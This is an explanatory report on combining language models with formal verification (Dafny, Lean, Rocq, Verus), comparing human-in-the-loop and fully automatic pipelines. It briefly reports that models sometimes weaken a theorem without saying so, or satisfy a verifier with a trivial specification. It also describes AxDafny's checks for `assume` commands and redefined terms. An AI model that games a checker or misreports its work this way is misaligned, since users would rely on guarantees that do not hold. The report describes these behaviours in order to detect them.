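# Human-in-the-loop and fully automated program synthesis with language models: reliability of results and manual effort

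## Specifications, proofs and the person's part in the work

Program synthesis means automatically producing a program from a description of what it should do. Today the description is often a few sentences of English, which a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code) turns into a program. This process does not guarantee that the program is correct. Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software*, point out that such models write calls to functions that do not exist, and that people given incorrect generated code often use it anyway.

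Formal verification can guarantee that a program meets its specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what the program must do. A person or a program writes the specification, and separate software accepts the code only with a mathematical proof that it meets the specification on every permitted input. The guarantee then doesn't depend on who or what wrote the code. Language models can now write the proofs as well as the programs. In some systems they do so from start to finish without human involvement, while in others a person corrects the specification, code, proof or plan along the way. How much of the work to automate depends on what can go wrong at each step.

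### What tests leave open

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in an array. A plausible program sets a running maximum to 0, goes through the array and replaces the maximum whenever it finds a larger number. It passes every test in which at least one number is zero or more. For example, given 3, 7 and 5, it returns 7. But given −4 and −2, it returns 0, which is not in the array.

A tester will find this bug only if they think to try negative numbers. Testing every input is infeasible, since an array of ten 32-bit integers has 2³²⁰ possible contents. Passing tests is evidence only about the tested cases, as Brun and colleagues put it, and many critical bugs turn up in edge cases that the tests did not cover. A specification avoids this problem because it is a general condition on inputs and outputs rather than a list of examples.

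### The largest element of an array, in Dafny

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which accepts code only if it can prove that the code meets its specification. Microsoft Research developed Dafny, and Amazon now supports it. The method below closely follows one in the University of Scranton's homework sheet *Proving Program Correctness using Dafny* (2025).

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
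  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> a[j] <= m
  ensures exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && a[j] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= k <= a.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < k ==> a[j] <= m
    invariant exists j :: 0 <= j < k && a[j] == m
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which the caller must meet by passing an array with at least one element. The two `ensures` lines are the postconditions, which the method must make true by the time it returns. The first is that the result `m` is at least as large as every element (`==>` means "implies", and Dafny numbers the elements from 0). The second is that `m` is one of the elements.

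Both postconditions are needed. Without the second, a method could return the largest element plus a million, and without the first, it could always return `a[0]`. Together they allow exactly one answer, and Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a copy of an example file that ships with Dafny, includes a small theorem stating this. If two numbers both meet the conditions for the same list, each is in the list and therefore at most the other, so they are equal. The precondition is also needed, because an empty array has no largest element and the first line of the body would read a value that isn't there.

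The loop is the difficult part to verify because the array can have any length, so the verifier cannot follow the loop pass by pass. The programmer therefore supplies loop invariants, statements that are true before the first pass and after every pass. In this example, the invariants are that `k` stays between 1 and the length of the array, `m` is at least as large as each of the first `k` elements, and `m` is one of those elements. The last two are the postconditions with `a.Length` replaced by `k`, which is a standard way to find an invariant.

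Dafny now has four things to check, and it runs the program for none of them.

1. *On entry to the loop.* `m` equals `a[0]` and `k` is 1, so "the first `k` elements" means `a[0]` alone. All three invariants hold, the first because the precondition makes the length at least 1.

2. *Over one arbitrary pass.* The verifier discards everything about `k` and `m` except the invariants and the loop condition. Lecture slides from the University of Washington show the trick: a `havoc` instruction gives the variables arbitrary values, and an `assume` then restores the invariant. Since `k` is below the length, `a[k]` exists. If `a[k]` is bigger than `m`, it becomes the new `m`, and it exceeds everything the old `m` exceeded. If it is not, `m` stays, and is at least `a[k]`. Either way the invariants hold again once `k` has gone up by one. What holds over an arbitrary pass holds over any number of them.

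3. *After the loop.* The loop stopped, so `k` is at least the length. By the invariant it is at most the length. So `k` equals the length, and the second and third invariants have turned into the two postconditions.

4. *Termination.* The quantity `a.Length - k` shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below zero. Dafny guesses this quantity by itself in simple cases; in harder ones the programmer writes it down.

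Restoring the bug by replacing `m := a[0]` with `m := 0` makes the check on entry fail, because the precondition doesn't guarantee that `a[0]` is equal to 0, or even at most 0. The check therefore finds the bug without anyone having to think of negative numbers.

Invariants can be wrong too. Writing `k < a.Length` in the first one is a subtle mistake, because the invariant fails on the last pass, when `k` reaches the length. If the programmer leaves out the upper bound altogether, Dafny rejects the second invariant because `a[j]` might be past the end of the array.

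Dafny also checks each method in isolation. When another method calls `Largest`, the verifier uses its precondition and postconditions and ignores its body. The proof covers only what somebody wrote in the specification. Dafny's tutorial illustrates this with an absolute-value method whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative. A caller cannot prove that the absolute value of 3 is 3, because a method that always returned 0 would meet the same specification.

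### Searching for a proof and checking one

The Dafny example contains no proof. Dafny translates the code and its annotations into Boogie, an intermediate language for verifiers, and then into logical formulas for Z3, an automatic solver. Z3 searches for values that would make a claim false. If it establishes that there are none, the claim holds. Verus does much the same for Rust programs.

This saves a great deal of writing, but the solver sometimes fails on a claim that is true. According to Dafny's tutorial, a rejection can mean that the code and specification disagree or that the tool could not find the proof, and the two can be hard to tell apart. A course file from the University of Utah gives an example. A method fills an array with the whole numbers from −n to n − 1, takes the maximum and claims that the result is at least n − 1. The claim is true because n − 1 is the last element,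 but verification failed until the programmer added an assertion that mentioned that element by its position. The assertion added no new fact, but it directed the solver to the element needed for the proof.

Proof assistants such as Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean work from the other end. Somebody writes the proof, and the tool checks every step. Dafny proves the uniqueness theorem about maxima with no help at all. In Lean a person might write:

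```
theorem max_unique (l : List Int) (m₁ m₂ : Int)
    (h₁ : m₁ ∈ l ∧ ∀ x ∈ l, x ≤ m₁)
    (h₂ : m₂ ∈ l ∧ ∀ x ∈ l, x ≤ m₂) : m₁ = m₂ :=
  Int.le_antisymm (h₂.2 m₁ h₁.1) (h₁.2 m₂ h₂.1)
```

The first three lines state the theorem and the fourth is the proof. It applies the second assumption to `m₁`, which gives `m₁ ≤ m₂`, applies the first assumption to `m₂`, which gives `m₂ ≤ m₁`, and combines the two. Lean's automation could finish something this small unaided, and Rocq has some automation too. For a big theorem, though, someone has to find the argument and spell out most of it. In return, that person can write a step down directly and never has to get a solver to find it. That makes proof assistants the usual choice for very intricate programs, such as compilers.

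### The trusted base

A proof guarantees something about a running program only if its trusted base is correct. The trusted base consists of the checker, the model of the machine or the programming language, the statement of the final theorem, and any axioms, which are statements the proof assumes without proving.

A proof assistant can have a small checker. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Leo de Moura, who created Lean, says that users need to trust only its kernel, the part that checks proofs. They can also export a proof and run it through other checkers, two of which now have correctness proofs. Dafny users have to trust more software. According to its user guide, Dafny translates a program into verification conditions, checks them with Boogie and a solver, and then compiles the program to a language such as C# or Java. A bug in any of these stages could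 invalidate the guarantee.

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a developer of verified compilers, reduces the ideal trusted base to two items, the specification and the proof checker. The most famous verified programs had longer lists. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into processor instructions, and it comes with a Coq proof that the instructions behave as the C program prescribes. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, set out what users still had to take on trust:

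- the formal definitions of C and of the processor's assembly language;
- the parser, the assembler and the linker, which had no proofs;
- the tools that turn Coq definitions into a runnable compiler;
- Coq itself.

Leroy, CompCert's main author, worried least about Coq and most about the formal definitions, because no proof can show that a formal definition of C matches what programmers and standards mean by C. By 2016, the parser had also been proved correct, but the assembler and linker still had not (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016, *CompCert*).

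The theorem's statement deserves the same suspicion. CompCert's theorem applies only when compilation succeeds, so a useless compiler that reported an error on every input would satisfy it, as Leroy notes.

The other landmark is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the machine. Its proof, written in the proof assistant Isabelle, assumed that the compiler and the hardware were correct. *Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed the kernel, reports that the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, but not the startup code or 600 lines of assembly.

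The proofs are still useful. Verification of seL4's C code found 144 bugs after testing and student projects had found 16. An outside group that tested C compilers with randomly generated programs reported more than 325 new bugs to compiler developers. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which the group's tool had found no wrong output, despite about six years of processor time spent trying.

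### What proofs cost when people wrote them

The figures in circulation for seL4 and CompCert differ, mostly because writers count different things.

| | Program | Proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | about 20 person-years for the proof |
| CompCert, 2009 | about 5,900 lines of Coq | about 32,000 lines of Coq | about 3 person-years for everything |
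| CompCert, 2014 | 15,000 lines of Coq | about 54,000 lines of Coq | 6 person-years for everything |

The seL4 proof took 20 person-years, of which about 9 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse and 11 into the proof of the kernel itself. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, so the proof, including the tools and libraries, took about nine times as much effort as the program. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites the figure of 11 person-years. Trustworthy Systems gives 25 for the whole project, including design and implementation, and expected a second attempt to take fewer than 10.

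Most of that labour went into invariants, which are statements about the kernel's data that hold before every system call and must hold again after it. The seL4 team proved more than 150 of them, and they accounted for 80 per cent of the effort in the larger of the proof's two stages. The invariants also made changes laborious. One new feature changed less than 5 per cent of the code but broke a number of invariants, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

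CompCert needed somewhere between three and a half and five and a half lines of proof for each line of compiler, based on figures from 2009 and 2014. In 2009 the entire Coq development was 42,000 lines, including language definitions and proofs, and only 14 per cent of it was the compiler. Leroy's *Compiler verification for fun and profit* (2014) describes a development of 100,000 lines, of which 15,000 were compiler code. A common summary, which Brun and colleagues repeat, combines these two totals and presents them as 100,000 lines of proof and 42,000 lines of compiler. CompCert's ratio of proof to code is far below seL4's, but the comparison is loose because Coq code is dense. Leroy estimated that 15,000 lines of it were equivalent to about 60,000 lines of Java.

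Full proofs took so much effort that very few teams attempted one. A language model that writes the proof reduces that effort, but proving was only part of the work people did on these projects.

### Five jobs, and who does them

Producing a verified version of the array method described earlier involves five tasks, and somebody has to do each one. The first is to *specify* the method by deciding that the array must not be empty and that the result is an element at least as large as all the others. The second is to *plan*, which here means choosing a single pass with a running maximum, and in a large project means dividing the program into parts and the proof into lemmas (intermediate theorems). The third is to *code* the method, and the fourth is to *prove* that it meets the specification. In Dafny, proving means supplying invariants and occasional hints for the solver; in Rocq or Lean,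 it means supplying the proof steps themselves. The last task is to *accept* the result, which means reading the theorem that the proof establishes, looking for assumptions that should not be there, and deciding whether the program is fit to use.

A person or a machine can write the specification, the code or the proof. Brun and colleagues expect machines to take over the code, the proof and the formal wording of the specification, leaving people to explain what they want in conversation with the system.

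In a *fully automatic pipeline*, no person acts between handing over the task and receiving the result. In a *human-in-the-loop system*, a person inspects or changes the specification, code, proof or plan while the work is under way. A pipeline is still fully automatic even if a person spends a week on the specification beforehand and another week reading the theorem afterwards.

Most systems combine automation with human work, so readers cannot tell how much a person contributed just from whether a system is called "fully automated" or "human-in-the-loop". Erfan and colleagues had seven openly available models write Dafny programs for 11 competition problems. With the problem description alone, almost every attempt failed. Gemma 4-31B eventually produced verified programs for 10 of the 11, but only with prompts that supplied the method's signature (its name, inputs and outputs) or fed the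 verifier's error messages back to the model. No one intervened during a run, but the researchers had already done part of the planning by writing the signatures. They had also written 60 Dafny programs by hand while working out how to phrase the prompts. Because a model can satisfy a verifier with a trivial specification, they also ran the verified programs on ordinary tests.

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes a more hands-on arrangement, tried in early 2026. The task was to prove that the existing code for one stage of CertiRocq, a compiler with a proof in Rocq, was correct. The author told an agent, a language model that works in a loop of editing files and running tools, to reuse the technique of an earlier proof, pointed it at one proof obligation after another, and explained the reasoning in plain English when it got stuck. The author and the agent shared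 the planning, but the agent wrote all 7,800 lines of the proof in about four days, some of it overnight with nobody watching. A comparable proof had taken the author several months by hand.

The same author gave simple algorithms to Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, which wrote and verified one of them in Lean on its own in about an hour. The essay still describes a person in the loop as essential for larger proofs, partly because models sometimes weaken a theorem to make the proof easier, without reporting the change. A proof checker cannot detect this, since the proof of the weaker theorem is valid, so a person has to compare the proved theorem with the one they asked for.

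## Deciding what the program must do

A verifier compares code with its specification and with nothing else, so a mistake in the specification survives every later step. The array maximum shows how little it takes. Delete the second postcondition of `Largest`, which requires `m` to be an element of the array, and Dafny accepts this program:

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
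  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> a[j] <= m
{
  m := 0;
  var k := 0;
  while k < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= k <= a.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < k ==> a[j] <= m
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

This is the faulty program from the discussion of tests. For −4 and −2 it returns 0, which is at least as large as both numbers, so the remaining postcondition holds and the proof is valid. A stronger prover or a smaller trusted base would therefore not catch the fault.

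*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses a search problem to illustrate the four ways a specification can go wrong. The task is to find the leftmost position of a number in a sorted array, or return −1 if the number is absent.

- A postcondition that accepts any position holding the number is too loose.
- A postcondition that forgets the −1 case is too strict.
- A precondition that forgets to require a sorted array is too loose.
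- A precondition that requires each element to exceed the one before is too strict, because it excludes arrays with repeated numbers.

People usually notice when a postcondition is too strict, because correct code fails to verify. They also usually notice when a precondition is too loose, if the proof needs the missing assumption. The opposite mistakes are more dangerous because they make the proof easier. A postcondition that is too loose lets wrong code through, and a precondition that is too strict removes the guarantee for some legitimate inputs. In the extreme case, no input meets the precondition and the theorem is vacuous, which people often notice only when they audit the finished proof.

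### Asking a person about examples

Someone who overlooks a missing `exists` clause can still say whether 0 is an acceptable answer for the array −4, −2. A single "no" rules out the incomplete specification. Interactive methods rely on questions like this, and most of what they do is find useful examples to ask about.

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system for ordinary Python code that takes its examples from a language model.

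1. The user supplies a description in English and the function's header.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. It scores a test by dividing the smaller of the two groups, those that pass and those that fail, by the larger. An even split scores 1, and a test on which all candidates agree scores 0.
4. The user sees the test with the highest score and answers that it should pass, that it should fail, or that the function need not handle this input. In a second version, the user supplies the correct output when the one shown is wrong.
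5. TiCoder discards the candidates that contradict the answer and picks another test. After a set number of questions, it returns the approved tests and a ranked list of the surviving programs.

One task asked for a function that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The description doesn't specify how many sequences are allowed, and some candidates accepted `aa_bb_cc` while others did not. The benchmark's author had meant exactly two, so a user can resolve the ambiguity by answering "no" when asked whether the function should accept `aa_bb_cc`.

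Fifteen programmers tried the method on three small tasks. For each task, the researchers made a list of five programs, one correct and the others faulty programs from GPT-3.5. Participants who received only the list judged it correctly 40 per cent of the time. Those who first answered two pass-or-fail questions were right 84 per cent of the time, and those who supplied the outputs themselves were right 64 per cent of the time. Only the gain from 40 to 84 per cent was statistically significant. Both groups that answered questions reported much less mental effort and took no longer. However, the researchers had picked tests that each eliminated one or two faulty programs, so the participants saw only useful questions.

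The study also shows how people get such questions wrong. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Every participant approved the correct answer, 0, when it was shown with the list 1, 2, 4, 6. When participants had to supply the answer, half wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might just as well have approved 3 if it had been shown to them. One wrong answer is enough to discard every correct candidate, so they recommend letting users skip a question.

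A second study measured what TiCoder could achieve if the answers were always right, using each benchmark problem's reference solution to simulate the user. It tracked first-try accuracy, the share of problems on which the top-ranked program passes the hidden tests. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 45.97 percentage points within five interactions, across four models. The results table covers seven models, and their average gain is about 33.5 points, even in the version where the simulated user supplies outputs. The GPT-4 models started at 61 to 70 per cent and gained 16 to 22 points, while some smaller models gained more than 50. Newer models start with even higher accuracy, so they have less to gain.

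Most of the benefit came from the first question. On one of the two benchmarks, a single pass-or-fail answer about a well-chosen test raised a GPT-4 model's score from 67 to 82 per cent. This helped about as much as putting all of the benchmark's own hand-written tests into the prompt, which raised the score to 81 per cent.

### Calculating the example that separates two candidates

TiCoder relies on the model to generate a test that distinguishes between candidate programs. For some restricted languages, an algorithm can compute such a test. Given any two regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings), an algorithm can find a string that one accepts and the other rejects, or prove that none exists. No algorithm can do this for every pair of Python programs.

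*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes PICK, a tool based on this fact. PICK handles regular expressions, access-control policies and linear temporal logic. Linear temporal logic is a notation for properties of sequences of events, such as "whenever the red light is on, the blue light is on then or later".

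PICK starts with about four candidates from a language model and groups those that mean the same. It then shows the user two short examples at a time on which the candidates disagree, and the user accepts each one, rejects it or marks it as unsure. Accepting an example counts in favour of every candidate that matches it and against the rest. Rejecting an example only counts against the candidates that match it, so that a candidate cannot win merely because the others lost. Two votes against a candidate eliminate it. In a sample run for Unix file paths, the user accepted `/a/a`, `../a/` and `/a` and rejected `//`, which left one pattern out of four.

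The threshold of two votes came from pilot studies. When one vote could eliminate a candidate, a large share of participants ended up with no candidates left, often because of a single mistake.

In the main studies, 50 people recruited online worked under each condition. One group read the candidates and chose. The other two groups used PICK, one with the candidates visible and one with them hidden. The table gives the share of correct outcomes.

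| Task | Reading the candidates | PICK, candidates visible | PICK, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern: words with b in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Pattern: 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Pattern: calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Pattern: variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Policy: accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Policy: gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% |
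| Policy: servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

The gains are statistically clear for the b-words, the dates and the accounting policy, and uneven on the other tasks. None of the candidates in the dates task was correct, but 32 of the 50 people who only read the candidates chose one. Even among the 13 people in that group who said they regularly used regular expressions, none got both the b-words and the dates right. An expert who only reads a generated specification may therefore approve a wrong one.

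For temporal logic, the researchers gave PICK to people with no assumed knowledge of the notation and compared them with trained participants in two earlier studies. The novices reached the right formula in 56 per cent of cases, against 43 and 44 per cent for the trained groups. The comparison favours the tool, because the trained participants had to write a formula, while the novices worked from a set of candidate formulas that always contained a correct one. Still, the novices did not read any formulas. Those who succeeded needed a median of 8 judgements for the problem with three candidates, 16 for seven candidates and 14 for nine. The researchers did not report the time per task, because they could not tell whether people working online were also doing something else.

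Even with PICK, between 16 and 42 per cent of the outcomes in the table were wrong, though many of these errors were visible to the user. In the policy study, people using PICK were two to four times as likely as the readers to eliminate every candidate. A user with no candidates left knows that something is wrong, but a reader who picks a slightly wrong policy may not find out for months.

### Checking a specification automatically

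Tests can also check a specification without anyone answering questions during the run, because Dafny verifies a call using only the called method's specification. Suppose a Dafny test calls `Largest` on 3, 7 and 5 and asserts that the result is 7. If the second postcondition is missing, Dafny can prove only that the result is at least 7. The assertion then fails verification, even though the faulty program returns 7 for this input and would pass the same test at run time.

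*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline built on this idea. It takes existing Dafny code, a comment stating the code's purpose, and a set of such tests. Language models then write the preconditions, postconditions, invariants and hints, and revise them when Dafny reports errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, working in parallel, produced annotations that verified for 108 of 110 mostly small programs. The models needed two attempts on average, at about 8 US cents per attempt.

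The researchers then compared the generated preconditions and postconditions with expert versions, and 106 of the 110 were logically equivalent. Three of the others had preconditions that were too loose, and one had a postcondition that was too strict. According to the comment in that last case, a search could return any position where a value occurs, but the generated postcondition required the first. Ordinary tests cannot catch this error, because Dafny can still prove them from a stricter postcondition. A test that should fail can catch it, such as an assertion that the result must be the first of two matching positions. If Dafny proves the assertion, the postcondition is too strict. With tests of this kind, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four.

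The person's job here is to write down expected results as tests, which the researchers had done in advance. In a small trial, seven master's students completed 86 per cent of their tasks with the tool and 42 per cent by hand, and the average time fell from 11.1 minutes to 6.2. The students were also given the tests, so these times exclude the work of specifying what the program must do.

Some gaps in a specification can be found without tests. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes specifications for existing C code and includes a probe that calls a function twice with the same arguments. The verifier must prove from the specification alone that the two results are equal. With one postcondition, `Largest` fails the probe, since 7 and 8 are both permitted answers for the array 3, 7, 5. With two, it passes, because an array has only one maximum value. A specification may leave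 a choice open on purpose, as in the search that can return any matching position, so a failed probe is only a reason to recheck it. SpecAgent passes the probe's result to an agent that criticises weak specifications and sends them back for improvement.

Three other agents plan which functions and loops need specifications, write them, and repair those that the verifier rejects. The repair agent can go back to an earlier function, because a weak specification there can make the proofs about its callers fail. On 50 programs averaging 456 lines, 97 per cent of the specifications that SpecAgent produced with the model DeepSeek-V4 described the code correctly, and its specifications covered 89 per cent of the benchmark's reference specifications. Coverage was 82 per cent before the criticism step, the same as for OpenAI's general coding agent, Codex, with GPT-5.6. A run makes at most ten agent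 calls, and quality levelled off after six to eight.

Clover brings in the third account of a program, its description in English. Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *Clover*, check each pair of the three in both directions:

- *Code and specification.* Dafny verifies the code. GPT-4 then writes new code from the specification alone, and Clover compares its outputs with those of the original on five inputs.
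- *Specification and description.* GPT-4 writes a new specification from the description, and Dafny must prove it equivalent to the original. GPT-4 also describes the specification in English and judges whether the two descriptions mean the same.
- *Code and description.* GPT-4 writes new code from the description and a new description from the code, and Clover compares each with its original in the same way.

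Clover accepts a program only if all six checks succeed. One of its examples finds the maximum of an array and includes both postconditions. If someone deleted the second postcondition, GPT-4 would restore it from the words "maximal element", and Dafny could not prove the two versions equivalent, so Clover would reject the program.

The checks differ considerably in strength. In one experiment, researchers weakened 60 specifications and left the code and descriptions unchanged. Writing new specifications from the descriptions exposed all 60 weakened ones, while writing new code from the weakened specifications exposed only 26 at the first attempt. This is probably because a model given a specification such as "at least as large as every element" takes it to mean the maximum and writes a correct program anyway. GPT-4's comparisons of English descriptions were also lenient and often missed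 omissions.

Together, the six checks rejected all 240 faulty variants of 60 textbook programs. They accepted 45 of the 60 correct originals with one try at each check and 52 with ten. Most of the wrongful rejections came from GPT-4's invalid Dafny syntax. In a published collection of 50 Dafny programs, 33 were simple enough for Clover. It accepted 24, all correct, and rejected nine, six of which were faulty although people had written them by hand.

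### How often models translate intent correctly

Faria and colleagues' result of 106 out of 110 is encouraging, but their models could read finished code and the programs were mostly simple. Agarwal and colleagues set agents a harder task: writing a precondition and a postcondition in Verus for each of 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, without seeing a solution. Each agent could test its draft on three valid examples and had a budget of $2.50 and a limit of 75 minutes per problem.

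To grade the answers, the researchers turned each specification into a program that accepts or rejects a concrete case, and ran it on an average of more than 200 cases per problem. Many of these came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's solutions. The researchers counted a specification as correct only if its program classified every case correctly.

In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8 per cent of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1. Three open-weight models scored lower, at 21.5 to 25.5 per cent, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. Developers have since released stronger models.

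GPT-5.3-Codex scored 58 per cent, but it would have scored 77 per cent if the graders had used only cases that a specification should accept. The difference comes from specifications that handle every valid case but also admit invalid inputs or wrong outputs. Difficulty with the underlying problem does not explain most of the failures, because the model solved 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification when the researchers asked it for an ordinary Python solution. They also asked it to judge its own specifications, and it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but were wrong.

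### When code and specification share a mistake

Suppose a tool infers a specification from the faulty program that starts its running maximum at 0. The strongest true postcondition is that `m` is the largest of 0 and the elements of the array. The code meets this postcondition, and the two-call probe also succeeds because the postcondition allows exactly one answer. Comparing the code with this specification cannot reveal the mistake, since both describe the same wrong function.

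In the study by Faria and colleagues, four specifications differed from the experts', and they show a mild form of this. All four matched the code where it departed from the comment. In one, the comment required a non-empty array, but the code also worked on an empty one, and the model left the requirement out.

For the same reason, SpecAgent's 97 per cent does not measure whether the code does what its users want. Inferred specifications are more useful as intermediate steps towards a separately chosen goal. Ma and colleagues tried this on 811 existing properties, such as the absence of run-time errors, and SpecAgent's specifications allowed the verifier to prove 604 of them. A proof that the code has no run-time errors is still sound if one of these specifications accurately describes a function's buggy behaviour.

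An English description gives the check an independent source, and Clover would catch the error in the running maximum because "largest element" does not mean "largest of 0 and the elements". The description stops helping when it is itself wrong, or when the model misreads it the same way each time. For example, the function for lowercase letters joined with an underscore was meant to accept exactly two sequences. If the model writes the code, the specification and the paraphrase for any number of sequences, all six checks can still succeed. Clover assumes a description precise enough to determine one result for every input, so somebody has to resolve any ambiguity first. Sun and colleagues did not test cases where the code, specification and description all change together. They argued that if the three still agree, the result is a correct version of some other program. That is true, but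 it may not be the program the user asked for.

### What each method asks of a person

| Method | What the person does | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| TiCoder | Judges up to five generated tests, or supplies their outputs | Wrong answers; behaviour that no test touched |
| PICK | Accepts or rejects short examples, typically 8 to 16 in the temporal-logic study | Wrong answers, though users often notice because no candidate survives |
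| Tests as a check on the specification | Writes expected results in advance, including some that must fail | Cases that nobody wrote down |
| Clover | Writes a precise description | Errors in the description and consistent misreadings of it |
| SpecAgent | Nothing, if the code already exists | Any bug in the code |
| A model alone, on contest problems | Nothing beyond the problem statement | 22 to 79 per cent of specifications wrong in May 2026 |

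The percentages in these studies come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but the questions clearly differ in difficulty. Judging a short string or an access request takes little knowledge of the notation, and the strings and requests get little longer as the pattern or policy grows. Supplying an output is harder, as the missing-number task showed, and may be impractical for a function that needs a long calculation. Reading the formal text produced the worst results in all seven tasks that Prasad and colleagues tabulated, although it looks like the quickest option because it involves only one question.

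For a Dafny or Verus specification, it makes sense to run the automatic checks first and ask a person only about what the checks cannot settle. Several independently generated specifications will disagree on some inputs, and the person should see those inputs. Neither TiCoder nor PICK does this for full preconditions and postconditions, where finding an input that distinguishes the candidates is harder than for regular expressions. The person should also see a few inputs on which all the candidates agree, because they may all reflect the same misreading of the request. In a large project, some of the specification is worked out only during the proof, so someone who knows what the program is meant to do has to stay available after the first version is settled.

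## Having a pipeline write the code and the proof unaided

Once someone has settled the specification, a fully automatic pipeline has a language model write both the code and the proof. Models often fail at the first attempt, so these pipelines run a repair loop in which the model proposes code or a proof, the verifier reports errors, and the model tries again.

### One method through the loop

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind for Dafny. For example, the loop might receive the specification of `Largest`, the array method from earlier, with an empty body.

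1. *Propose.* A language model reads the file and returns a complete version of it, with code, loop invariants and any hints for the solver. Say the code is right, but the model has left out the invariant that `m` is one of the first `k` elements.
2. *Check for changes.* A script confirms that every original precondition and postcondition is still there. Another looks for commands such as `assume`, which make Dafny accept a claim without proof.
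3. *Verify.* Without that invariant, Dafny reports that the second postcondition might not hold, and gives the line. For some failures it can also supply values that break the claim.
4. *Repair.* The report goes back to the model together with the whole previous attempt. A separate model call keeps notes on the lessons of all earlier attempts and rewrites them each time. The model adds the missing invariant, and the new file goes through the same checks.
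5. *Review.* When Dafny accepts a file, another model reads it for tricks that the scripts miss, such as redefining a term in the specification so that it is always true.

The loop stops when a file passes every check or when it reaches the limit on attempts, which is 20 in the standard setup. Dafny's error message about the postcondition would look much the same if the code actually returned a number from outside the array, so the model has to work out whether to change the code or the proof.

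Breen and colleagues ran AxDafny on two sets of tasks. DafnyBench consists of 782 existing programs with their invariants and assertions removed, and the model only has to put those back. The other set, which they built themselves, has 250 programming-contest problems. The model gets a description and a formal specification for each, and has to write the code as well. The table gives the percentage of tasks that ended in a verified program.

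| Tasks | Model | One attempt | With the repair loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5 | 92.7 |
| DafnyBench | GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 54.6 | 88.9 |
| Contest problems, easy | GPT-5.5 | 13 | 75 |
| Contest problems, medium | GPT-5.5 | 14 | 52 |
| Contest problems, hard | GPT-5.5 | 4 | 28 |

AxDafny's best result on DafnyBench is 725 of 782 programs (92.7 per cent). DafnyPro, the strongest earlier system, reached 86.2 per cent with a hand-built library of proof hints and 76.2 per cent without it. AxDafny uses no such library, so in this case repeated attempts more than made up for the lack of hints. Most of the gain came within the first five attempts.

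On the contest problems, the overall rate rose from 11.6 to 56.4 per cent, and extra attempts kept helping for longer, probably because the model sometimes had to change the algorithm as well as the proof. The 75 per cent on easy problems seems to come from GPT-5.5 at its low reasoning setting. In a separate comparison on those problems, the low setting verified 75 and the medium setting 86, so the loop can do better than 75 per cent.

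The researchers then translated the verified programs into Python and ran them on the contests' own tests. Of the 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems, only 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none failed by giving a wrong answer. The specifications define what the result must be but don't limit how long the program may take, and a slow program that tries every possibility is often easier to prove correct than a clever one. Dafny's translation to Python also produces slow code, so the 38 understates how many of the algorithms were efficient enough. Anyone who needs speed has to ask for it separately and test for it, because the proof doesn't cover running time.

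### Why repeated attempts are safe

When a program is checked with ordinary tests, making twenty attempts at it makes it more likely that an incorrect version will pass.

If each try independently has a chance p of producing a correct program with a proof that the verifier accepts, at least one of k tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.2 and k = 10, that is about 89 per cent. A sound verifier with a correct specification never accepts a wrong program, so extra tries take time and money but don't make an accepted program less reliable.

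With a test suite in place of the verifier, wrong programs can also pass. Each try produces a correct program that passes (probability p), a wrong program that passes (probability e), or a failure. The loop stops at the first pass, so a share e/(p + e) of the accepted programs is wrong, however many tries the loop takes. For p = 0.2 and e = 0.02, the share is 0.02/0.22, or about 9 per cent.

| Check | Tries | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Nothing accepted |
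|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound verifier | 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Sound verifier | 10 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| Tests with e = 0.02 | 1 | 20% | 2% | 78% |
| Tests with e = 0.02 | 10 | 83% | 8% | 8% |

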